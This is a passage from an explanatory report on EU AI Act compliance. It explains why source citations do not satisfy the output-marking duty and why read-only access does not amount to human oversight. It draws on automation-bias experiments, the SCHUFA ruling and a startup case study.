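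### Whether an exemption covers the letters

The Act exempts AI systems from the marking duty to the extent that they only assist with standard editing, or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission counts grammar correction, formatting and translation as exempt, but not summaries. If a caseworker writes a letter and the assistant corrects the spelling or translates it into Polish, the agency does not have to mark the result. If the assistant drafts the letter from the case file, it generates new content, so the exemption does not apply. The letter still needs a mark if a caseworker then adds two paragraphs, because the duty also covers text that mixes human and AI writing.

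Systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes are also exempt. An agency with a fraud unit might be able to use this exemption for that unit's investigations. The exemption would not cover ordinary letters about entitlement, even if the same system wrote them.

The duty to mark does not cover output that only reproduces existing content. For example, a system that found the right standard letter in a library and displayed it unchanged would not need to mark it. The benefits assistant composes its own sentences, so this exception does not apply to it.

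The guidelines also exempt certain industrial and business applications if the output is strictly technical, is meant only for a limited and predefined group of professionals, and is not intended for use outside the organisation, with safeguards to keep it inside. The assistant's answers to caseworkers come fairly close, because they stay on screens inside the agency. But the Commission's examples include engineering designs and technical instructions, and an answer about a person's right to a benefit does not seem strictly technical. The letters do not qualify, because the agency writes them to send to applicants.

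Article 50(2) requires the agency to mark the text however carefully a caseworker reads it. The exemption most likely to mislead the team belongs to a different duty, in Article 50(4), which requires deployers to disclose that they used AI for deepfakes and for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers need not disclose AI text if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A caseworker who reads and signs every letter appears to meet these conditions, but Article 50(2) has no such exemption.

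### Visible labels, terms of use and chatbot notices

Other measures do address the use of AI but still do not amount to marking. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which embeds a detectable signal of artificial origin in the content, from labelling, which gives people a visible notice.

Suppose the agency prints "Drafted with AI" at the bottom of every letter. This label is much closer to the required property than a citation is, because it identifies the letter as AI-drafted. Software could search for the phrase, but it would miss any other wording, and a caseworker could easily delete the line. The Commission accepts visible labels as an addition to the machine-readable mark, so the agency could keep the line for its applicants but would still need a watermark.

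A sentence in the agency's terms of use, such as "we may use AI to prepare correspondence", is further from meeting the duty to mark AI output. It puts no mark on individual letters, so nobody could use it to tell an AI draft from a caseworker's.

A chatbot notice answers a separate duty. Article 50(1) requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A message at the start of the conversation will usually do. The European Commission lists techniques that are not enough for this duty on their own:

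- disclosures that appear only in terms and conditions, web addresses or documentation
- machine-readable marks that users cannot perceive at the point of interaction
- ambiguous signals, such as calling the system an "assistant"
- general statements, such as "Services on this website use AI"
- purely technical descriptions, such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models)

An invisible watermark can therefore fail to satisfy Article 50(1), because someone chatting with a machine needs to know at once that it is a machine, without running a test. The same watermark can help to satisfy Article 50(2), since a reader who finds a paragraph on a website months later was not in the conversation and has only the text to examine.

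| Measure | Tells people they are dealing with AI, Article 50(1) | Marks the output, Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice at the start of a chat | Usually enough | No |
| Invisible watermark with a detector | Not enough alone | Can be enough for free-form text |
| Visible label on a document | Depends on whether the reader interacts with the system | Useful addition |
| Clause in the terms of use | Not enough alone | No |
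| Source citation | No | No |

The benefits agency may not need a chatbot notice. The Commission considers the use of AI obvious when properly trained employees use an internal assistant and know what it is. Applicants do not interact with the assistant as long as a caseworker properly reviews each letter and sends it; the mere possibility of review is not enough. A team could correctly find that Article 50(1) requires nothing further, write "Article 50: not applicable" and overlook the marking duty two lines below. If the agency later opened the assistant to the public, it would need both the notice and the mark.

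### A published case of the same swap

Kadaboina's protocol for AI agents comes with a mapping to the law, and the entry for Article 50 contains much the same mistake as the agency's file. Under the protocol, an agent attaches a record to each consequential claim it makes. The record classes the claim as a measurement, an inference, an analogy or a citation, and includes what an auditor needs to check it. The results go into a log.

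Kadaboina argues that regulators in several countries want such records, and includes a table that matches legal rules to parts of the protocol. One row covers Articles 14 and 50 of the AI Act together and restates their requirements as effective human oversight and "decision disclosure". Kadaboina adds that the log, together with a web address for discovering the protocol, "provides the disclosure surface Article 50 requires".

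The restatement already changes the required property. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with AI and to mark AI output. It requires deployers to give notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and to disclose deepfakes and certain published texts. It doesn't require either group to disclose how a system reached a decision. A log that lets an auditor retrace a decision may be very useful under other rules, such as those on credit refusals that Kadaboina also discusses, but it doesn't do what Article 50 requires.

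The protocol does have features that resemble marking, since each record names the agent that made the claim and can carry a digital signature. If the record also stated that an AI system had generated the text, and stayed with the text, it might serve as signed metadata. But in one of the two formats that Kadaboina describes, the record is in a separate field from the content, so a caseworker who copied the text into a letter would not copy the record with it. If the log stays on a server, it is closer to the logging that the Code accepts only as a supplement. The web address does not satisfy Article 50(1) either, because the Commission lists disclosure only in a web address as an insufficient technique.

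Kadaboina wrote before the August 2026 deadline and notes that official guidance was not yet final. Kadaboina also warns that the paper maps "structural alignment, not substantive sufficiency", and that courts have not settled whether such records would satisfy any of the regulations. That warning concerns how much the records would prove. The entry for Article 50 is still wrong, because even flawless records would leave the output unmarked. Kadaboina calls the protocol necessary infrastructure for compliance, but the marking duty does not require it. A chatbot that watermarks its answers and offers a good detector can comply without logging any claims.

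The technical work behind the protocol is careful. The software passes 84 tests, and an exhaustive check of small models of the protocol covered 38,563 states without finding a violation. These results support the claim that the records behave as designed. They have no bearing on the legal mapping, though a compliance officer could easily take them as support for it.

### How far providers mark their output

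About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Both providers and deployers can sign. A signature is a promise and does not show that any particular system marks its output.

In August 2026, Anthropic said new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide and that it would add watermarks to older models over the following months. By early December, its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. Claude also attaches signed metadata to supported files. Anyone can check files for this metadata at no charge, but only selected organisations can use the text detector.

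Other large providers differ in which types of output they watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking focused on images and audio rather than text. Google uses its SynthID system for text, photos, audio and video, according to industry coverage cited by United Nations University.

All of this is based on providers' own descriptions of what they do. To measure their actual practice, an auditor would have to collect output from each system and run the matching detector on both that output and human writing. Public tools that read C2PA metadata make much of this possible for images and other files. Auditing text depends on the providers, because an auditor needs the key or access to the detector to see a watermark. The Code requires its signatories to give independent researchers free access, which makes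 such audits possible in principle.

A mark can also cover more than the law requires. The Commission exempts translations from the duty, but Anthropic's watermark still appears in them because Claude chooses every word. If the agency's assistant translated a caseworker's letter, a detector might report AI involvement even though all the content came from the caseworker. The agency would need to explain this to applicants, who might otherwise wrongly conclude that a machine had decided their claim.

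The agency built its assistant on a purchased model, so its letters may already contain a watermark that the team has never looked for. If so, the "met" in the file could be partly true, but for a reason missing from the file. The Code lets a provider rely on marks and tests from its model supplier, but the provider remains responsible for the result. Anthropic likewise tells companies that build on Claude to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products.

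To support the entry properly, the team would first find out which model and settings the assistant uses and whether they add a watermark. It would then run the supplier's detector on a sample of finished letters, including short ones and ones caseworkers had edited, and on letters caseworkers wrote without the assistant. It would also check whether the agency's document software strips the metadata when saving a PDF, and make sure applicants can check the files they receive. If the detector found the mark in nearly all of the assistant's longer letters and almost none of the caseworkers' own, the agency would have good evidence that its marks are reliable and could remove the citations from the entry.

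## Read-only design and the duty of human oversight

In its other entry, the agency cites a permission setting as proof that it has met the duty of human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. In December 2027, this requirement starts to apply to the uses listed in Annex III.

### What the overseer must be able to do

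Under the AI Act's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
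- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Oversight has to address risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, concludes that the overseer's task therefore goes well beyond catching inaccurate answers. If an assistant were right 97% of the time but made most of its mistakes on claims from migrants, somebody would have to notice that pattern as well as the individual mistakes.

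The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent staff with enough authority, as Bauer notes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a report on human oversight in 2025. A summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), lists conditions for effective oversight, including access to all the information needed to evaluate a decision and freedom to act without fear of repercussions. If a manager demands a written explanation every time a caseworker departs from the assistant's answer, the caseworker will probably learn not to override it, even though they can in theory.

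Official guidance on these duties has been slow to arrive. In May, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) noted that the Commission's draft guidelines covered only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on how to comply would follow.

### What read-only access guarantees

If the assistant can reach the records only through its read-only account, its mistakes cannot affect a claim until a person acts on them. This is a strong guarantee, but it would hold just as well with no one present, so it does not ensure human oversight.

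| Ability in Article 14(4) | What read-only access supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Know the limits and monitor | Nothing | Whether caseworkers know which questions the assistant gets wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing | Whether they notice that they have stopped checking |
| Interpret the output | Nothing | Whether they can tell a settled rule from a guess |
| Disregard, override or reverse | A chance to reject the answer before it takes effect | Whether they have the time, knowledge and authority to reject it |
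| Stop the system | No action on a claim that anyone would need to interrupt | Whether anyone can withdraw the assistant from use |

Knowing the system's limits can be hard even for its provider. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a recruitment system that uses another company's language model to score and shortlist applicants. They warn that a provider may not get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier, which makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system. The benefits agency depends on a supplier's model in the same way, so its caseworkers can learn about the model's weaknesses only if somebody at the agency learns of them first.

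Read-only access helps most with disregarding an answer, because the caseworker has nothing to undo. But to reject a wrong answer, the caseworker must first suspect that it is wrong.

An assistant that takes no actions still needs a stop button. If the rules on work abroad change on 1 January and the assistant keeps giving the old answer, a supervisor needs a way to remove it from every caseworker's screen that morning, and the caseworkers need to be able to handle claims without it.

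A read-only system can be subject to less human oversight than one with write access. In one imagined office, a read-only system recommends whether to grant each claim, and a single reviewer enters the decisions. She gets through 400 cases in a seven-hour day, which leaves 63 seconds for each, and she sees the recommendation but no reasons. In another imagined office, the system enters decisions itself. Its reviewers see the reasons and the file, have time to read both, and can reverse any decision, which they regularly do.

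Suppose each system handles 400 cases a day and gets 5% of them wrong. If the reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, the number of wrong decisions left standing is

400 × 0.05 × (1 − *c*)

If the hurried reviewer catches a quarter of the errors, 15 wrong decisions stand each day. If the reviewers in the other office catch 80%, four do. The permission setting doesn't appear in the formula, but it does affect when a correction comes. The hurried reviewer stops the errors she catches before they reach anyone, whereas in the other office a claimant may go without money until somebody reverses the refusal. Where a decision is hard to undo, the earlier correction could matter more than a better catch rate. That is a reason to limit what the system can do, but the limit doesn't help the hurried reviewer catch more errors.

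### The best case for the team

The team has a serious argument. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and an assistant that can only advise has very little autonomy. A caseworker who knows benefits law takes every action and already answers for the decision. The EDPS (2026) likewise accepts, in a checklist on human intervention, that lower-risk processing may justify lighter oversight.

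The agency does not need a mechanism for halting payments halfway through, because the assistant makes no payments. But autonomy is only one of the factors in Article 14(3). A claimant who wrongly loses next month's rent money is harmed just as much when a person enters the refusal. The EDPS expects more formal and robust oversight of processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights.

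The wording on automation bias is a bigger problem for the team. Under Article 14(4), overseers need to be aware of this bias particularly when a system provides "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", as the benefits assistant does. Legislators evidently saw a system that advises and leaves the act to a person as a typical setting for automation bias, so the team can hardly cite that arrangement as protection against it.

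Bauer reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by placing a person between the output and the decision if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. This guidance concerns which systems the duties cover and does not settle what counts as adequate oversight.

### A score that counted as a decision

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument about who decides. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and supplies them to lenders. A woman whom a lender had refused a loan asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said it only sent information to its partners, who "made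 the actual contractual decisions".

The dispute concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the score played a "determining role" in whether a bank granted credit. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, with exceptions for contracts that need them, laws that authorise them and explicit consent.

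The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring company would not have to explain its method to the applicant. The bank might have that duty but could not fulfil it, because it generally doesn't have the information.

SCHUFA's scores were read-only in the sense that matters to the benefits agency, since they only supplied information for somebody else to act on. The judges still treated the score as the decision.

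The agency's situation differs from SCHUFA in several ways. The judgment interprets the GDPR rather than the AI Act and does not specify how much human review would have been enough. The agency both builds and uses its assistant, so there is no gap between two companies. The result also depended heavily on the facts. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, it was not obvious that a score is a decision, and the judges relied on the German court's account of how strongly lenders draw on it. SCHUFA therefore doesn't prove that the agency's caseworkers are failing to oversee the assistant. It does show that the team needs evidence of what happens in practice before it can conclude that the person who takes the last step is actually making the decision.

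The rate at which caseworkers depart from the assistant's answers is hard to interpret. If the assistant is right 98% of the time, perfect overseers would depart from 2% of its answers, but so would overseers who rejected one answer in fifty at random. The agency would need to know what caseworkers do when the answer is wrong.

### What people do with wrong advice

Researchers can study this directly by deliberately giving people wrong or biased advice. In the experiments below, people made decisions with advice from an AI, as the agency's caseworkers do with their assistant.

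Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people to choose candidates for job interviews. They analysed 1,526 choices by 528 participants recruited online in the United States. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four, two White and two not, had similar qualifications, so a participant had to favour one group or the other. The researchers chose the time limit to reflect real recruitment. It allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate, which is about what the reviewer with 400 cases has for each case.

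For high-status jobs, participants with no AI advice favoured White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, which the researchers had modelled on real language models, participants favoured White candidates at rates statistically indistinguishable from the AI's.

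The AI's recommendations also influenced participants who rated them as poor. For high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when they had no advice. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and no single choice was a mistake. The harm appeared only across many choices. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people catch factual errors, but it is relevant to fundamental rights, because a reviewer who looks at one case at a time may be unable to see that the system favours a group.

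*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested factual errors and examined 122 questions on which confidence was low and human judgement was most needed. The AI answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the time. On average, they did not do measurably worse than people without help. But an organisation that sends its hardest cases to people as a safeguard would get less protection than it expects.

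Training does not fully solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed suggestions did significantly worse. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. A deployer might file a training certificate as evidence under Article 26, but these results show that someone who holds one can still be misled.

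*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues which found that expertise helps. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
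|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A benefits office should not expect the same figures, since the system was simulated and made errors far more often than anyone would accept from a real product. But Bauer argues that people's ability to oversee a system declines precisely when the system is good. He assumes this rather than testing it, but it is plausible that a caseworker who has seen 300 correct answers will read the next one less closely.

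Other research is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own work. Other studies of this kind did find bias, but it was much weaker.

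*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors simply adopted a chatbot's text. Software trained to tell whether a note came from a consultation with the chatbot's help did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

Caseworkers are experts doing their own jobs, so the more alarming figures probably overstate how often they would follow a wrong answer. The survey's explanation is that people check when they have a reason to. Office conditions therefore matter a great deal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Read-only access may help with accountability, since a caseworker's name is on every decision, but it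 does not change a screen that hides the assistant's reasons or a quota of 400 cases a day.

The agency could test its own caseworkers by planting wrong answers among real ones in a training environment and counting how many they catch. It would also have to count the correct answers they reject, because someone who rejects everything catches every error without exercising any judgement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, requires both measurements for this reason.

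### What a read-only design contributes

None of this justifies giving the assistant write access. A system that can change records may repeat one mistake across thousands of claims in a few seconds. With a read-only assistant, the same mistake spreads only as fast as people act on it, and each of them has a chance to notice it. If caseworkers catch half the wrong answers about work abroad, half the affected claimants avoid the consequences, and the first caseworker to notice can warn the others.

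Read-only access also makes good oversight easier, because the agency can concentrate on the quality of caseworkers' judgement and doesn't need to build ways to undo the assistant's actions. The permission export belongs in the compliance file as evidence for the entries on risk management (Article 9) and cybersecurity (Article 15). It can also appear under human oversight, provided the agency states there that the export proves the assistant's output cannot take effect before a caseworker has had a chance to reject it.

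The agency's screen design can weaken even that. Suppose the assistant fills in the decision form and the caseworker only has to press "save". The assistant still has no write access to the records, because the caseworker's account does the saving. But accepting the answer now takes one click, while rejecting it takes several minutes of typing. An inspector who checked only the permission settings would miss this difference, because they are the same in both designs.

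Recruitment systems show another limit. In the process Punzi and colleagues describe, software scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and human recruiters make the final decision. Recruiters can reject anyone on the list, but they may never look at an applicant whom the software ranked too low to appear on it, even though the software formally rejected nobody.

### Logs, approval clicks and explanations

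Teams can also offer other safeguards in place of human oversight. All of them can support it, and none guarantees it.

**Logs** record what the system and its users did. They are essential for working out afterwards why a claimant lost a benefit, and the Act requires record-keeping separately, in Article 12. But a log can be complete even if nobody questioned any of the system's answers for a year. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs among seven methods for verifying human oversight. It classes all seven as controls, meaning processes and safeguards, rather than tests. For technical robustness it lists several tests, such as deliberately attacking the system to find weaknesses. Under one of the oversight methods, assessors check whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene, but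 the list includes no experiment to determine whether they can.

An approval click doesn't show whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the file or two seconds. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that many organisations implement oversight as a single review step or a nominal approval screen, which gives the reviewer little insight into the system and little power to intervene. It warns that this can encourage people to rely on the system too much. An approval step can also make matters worse if colleagues who handle the case later assume that somebody has already checked it.

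Explanations come closest, because Article 14(4) requires that overseers can interpret the output, and reasons often help with that. The hurried reviewer would be better placed if she could see some, but it is less clear whether she would catch more errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. The explanations did not make people more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reaches a similar view and adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to check independently. A citation that takes the caseworker straight to the relevant paragraph of the statute might therefore do more for oversight than a fluent account of the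 assistant's reasoning. The agency's citations could be some help here, although they are useless for marking.

*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) combines logs and explanations in its compliance mapping. TRACE is a framework for monitoring how well an organisation can explain its AI system's decisions. It scores the quality of the explanations and calculates the share of decisions without a good enough explanation. When an overall risk score based partly on this share reaches a threshold, the framework sends critical decisions to human review.

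Pathak's table restates Article 14(1) as "human oversight mechanisms" and lists the evidence as documentation of the trigger and a log of the cases sent to people. The restatement drops the word "effectively", and so leaves out most of the requirement. The log can show that a case reached a reviewer, but not that the reviewer understood it, had time for it or was free to reverse the decision.

The trigger also responds to poor explanations rather than wrong decisions. The fraud detection system in Pathak's case study handles 50,000 transactions a day and was 98.46% accurate in tests. At that rate it would make about 770 mistakes a day. A mistake with a clear and consistent explanation would not raise the risk score.

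Another row cites Article 14(5) for the ability to override the system, but that ability is in Article 14(4)(d). Article 14(5) requires two competent people to verify certain biometric identifications separately. The paper also states that Article 14 became enforceable on 2 August 2026, although the EU had already postponed it. Pathak presents the table as a starting point for legal teams and not as legal advice, but a team that copied it into a compliance file would also copy these errors.

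Sending doubtful cases to people is still a sensible use of their limited time. The log would be much better evidence of oversight if it also recorded what each reviewer saw, how long they spent on the case, and how often they had reversed a decision that later proved wrong.

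## Why teams put one property in place of another

The benefits agency is invented, but a real company did a similar exercise in November 2025. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how an AI startup compared its product with the AI Act. The startup makes software that trains industrial workers and supports them in their tasks, and it has about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was both the researcher and the company's AI governance officer, which gave the study access that outsiders rarely get but also gave Jarvers a stake in the outcome. A researcher from outside the company helped run the session and took independent notes.

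Jarvers had condensed the relevant articles into 14 requirements. Eight employees, seven of them engineers or developers, had 90 minutes to work through the list. In three groups, they wrote down what the company already did about each requirement and what else it could do. Together they then placed the ideas on a chart of impact against effort. The schedule allowed 20 minutes for existing practice, or about four minutes per requirement, since each group had four or five on average. One participant said the requirements "could mean everything and nothing".

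### How the team reacted to the requirements

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos sort the results into three patterns. In *convergence*, the law requires something the developers want anyway. For example, they wanted detailed logs to trace errors, and the Act requires logs too. In *disconnection*, the developers see the requirement only as paperwork. They rated the benefit of technical documentation, beyond compliance itself, as negligible. In *existing practice*, the team concludes that it already satisfies the requirement and only has to document this. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos put three requirements wholly in this group: telling users that they are dealing with AI, cybersecurity and human oversight.

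A team can most easily substitute one property for another when it relies on existing practice, because it starts from a feature it has and looks for a requirement that the feature might satisfy. Relying on existing practice also takes the least time. The startup needed about two hours to check its AI disclosures and record that nothing had to change. Installing the logging tool took 32 hours of developers' time, and the chief technology officer capped the work so that it would not delay a delivery to a customer. After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that AI governance competes with product quality for time and resources, which gives a team good reason to hope that what it already does is enough.

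Companies log, test and secure their software for business reasons. Sometimes that is enough, and a law that requires the same things may add little.

### Four entries from the startup

The startup's product is not high-risk, so the oversight, cybersecurity and logging duties do not apply to it. The company was preparing early, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos do not claim that it complies. Four of its entries are still useful because they show how a conscientious team matched its practices to the law.

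| Requirement | What the startup relied on | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Reviewing, access controls, no autonomous actions | Partial match |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Measures aligned with its ISO 27001 certificate | Swap, if the certificate is the only evidence |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | A feature name, an icon and an opening message | Probably sound |
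| Logging (Article 12) | Logs that identify the customer organisation but not the person | Openly partial, though the missing part would not apply to this product |

Of the three oversight measures, reviewing comes closest to what Article 14 requires, because a person who reviews an answer can reject it. Access controls determine who can use the software, and "no autonomous actions" repeats the benefits agency's read-only argument. One developer described the design as creating a "feeling of co-creation", which a user could have while accepting every suggestion. The team planned to document the design with screenshots and workflow diagrams, which would show that a review step exists but not whether users catch mistakes. It also planned warnings about automation bias, so it had noticed at least one ability an overseer needs that its existing design did not address.

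The cybersecurity entry relies on an ISO 27001 certificate, which concerns how an organisation manages information security. But Article 15 requires the AI system itself to withstand attacks, including those specific to AI, such as manipulated training data or inputs designed to make the model fail. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos explain this difference for the company's other certificate, ISO 42001, which covers an organisation's processes for governing AI, whereas the Act sets requirements for each system. They don't apply the point to ISO 27001. The team's further plans included scanning inputs, analysing AI-specific threats and regular penetration tests, which would provide evidence about the system because testers attack the software to find weaknesses.

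The most important part of the disclosure entry is the message that appears when a user opens the chat, which warns that AI can make mistakes and advises the user to check the results. The entry fits the European Commission's guidelines fairly well, although the Commission published them eight months after the workshop. Under them, an opening notice is usually enough, and a recognisable AI symbol can complement it. A name that resembles a famous chatbot's would probably be too ambiguous on its own. The team would still have to check that users with disabilities can perceive the message and that it states explicitly that the user is dealing with a machine.

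Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos themselves reported the gap in the logs. They wrote that the new tool "partially addresses" Article 12, because the logs of certain high-risk systems must identify the people who verified the results. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, that rule covers only the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, which identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. A training tool for industrial workers would not fall under it, even if it were high-risk for another reason. The company therefore recorded a shortfall against a rule that would not have applied to it, which is the opposite of passing off one property as another.

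The plan for output marking mixes relevant and irrelevant properties in a single line. The team wanted to attach metadata to its content with the origin, time, sources and edit history. Software could use the origin to recognize that an AI system had produced the content, but it could not use the sources for this, for the same reason that it cannot use the agency's citations.

### Answering an easier question

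Psychologists have studied a similar error in individuals. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, call it *attribute substitution*. Someone trying to judge an attribute that is hard to assess instead judges a related one that comes to mind more easily. In compliance files, the hard attribute is the required property and the easy one is the substituted property.

Daniel Kahneman described the main experiments in his 2002 Nobel Prize lecture. He and Amos Tversky wrote a description of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent, tidy, not very creative and not much interested in other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, made up of graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom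 was to be studying them.

The psychology students knew that the sketch was based on dubious personality tests from Tom's school days, so they should have given it little weight and relied mostly on the size of each field. Kahneman and Tversky had also written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, which made resemblance and size negatively correlated (−0.65). The students' rankings by likelihood nevertheless matched the rankings by resemblance almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97), so they had in effect reported similarity when asked for probability.

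In a related experiment, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Among those who ranked descriptions of her by probability, 89% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That order can't be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Among those who ranked by similarity instead, 85% gave the same order, which is reasonable for similarity.

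Kahneman considers whether people understand the question differently, and concludes that this is unlikely in his case because educated people know that probability is not similarity. Misunderstanding deserves more weight as an explanation when the question is about a legal duty. A developer who has never read Article 14 may sincerely think that "human oversight" means that a person takes the last step. That developer needs to see the legal text, while a colleague who knows the text but slips into judging something easier needs a prompt to go back to it.

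Kahneman says people substitute an easier attribute for a harder one when the two are related and the easier one comes readily to mind. The agency's citations meet both conditions. They relate to transparency and appear under every answer, while a watermark is invisible. A recent question can also bring an attribute to mind. In a 1988 study by Strack, Martin and Schwarz, students reported how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. A team that has just documented its citation feature might likewise give it as the answer in the next row of the form.

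The experiments make this explanation plausible but do not establish it for compliance work. The participants answered alone and had nothing at stake. Several people read a compliance file over weeks, and each has a chance to notice the error. But later readers see the finished answer next to the article number and may never ask themselves the harder question.

### When the measure becomes the goal

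An organisation can also train its staff to confuse a property with the evidence for it. Companies often measure broad aims with numbers, such as a survey score for customer satisfaction. Managers may then act as though the score were the aim, which *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) calls *surrogation*. The idea builds on attribute substitution and adds the effect of pay. In two experiments, participants were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several.

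*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) tested pay and company culture together. Eighty people recruited online acted as managers, read a short business case and made decisions. They received either a fixed sum or more money for better results, and their imaginary company valued either control or flexibility. Performance pay clearly increased surrogation. Culture made no significant difference, but with only about 20 people in each of the four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

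Measures may also be easier to think about. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* compared brain activity as people processed phrases about measures and about strategy. Regions that respond more to concrete words than abstract ones were also more active for the measures. That fits the idea that a survey score is easier to hold in mind than customer satisfaction, though it doesn't show that people make worse decisions as a result.

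In a self-assessment, the number of requirements marked "met" is a single measure of compliance. If a manager's bonus or the launch date depends on that number, these experiments suggest that the manager will begin to treat marking every requirement "met" as compliance itself. The startup study reports no such bonus, so it neither supports nor weakens this explanation. People who check the file can make the same substitution. Akinyele gives the example of auditors who treat completing every step of the audit programme as a good audit, although the programme only sets the minimum.

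Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found less surrogation among managers who had chosen the strategy themselves. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help. Akinyele summarises this result as a reason to involve managers in choosing the measures, but the finding concerns choosing the strategy. The difference matters for compliance because a team can choose how to demonstrate human oversight but not whether the law requires it.

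At the startup, the developers helped decide how to meet each requirement, and one later wrote of seeing governance "less like a necessary evil". Such a change in attitude may make people work harder on compliance. The 2013 experiment gives less reason to think that it will stop them from confusing the evidence with the requirement, because legislators had already chosen the aim.

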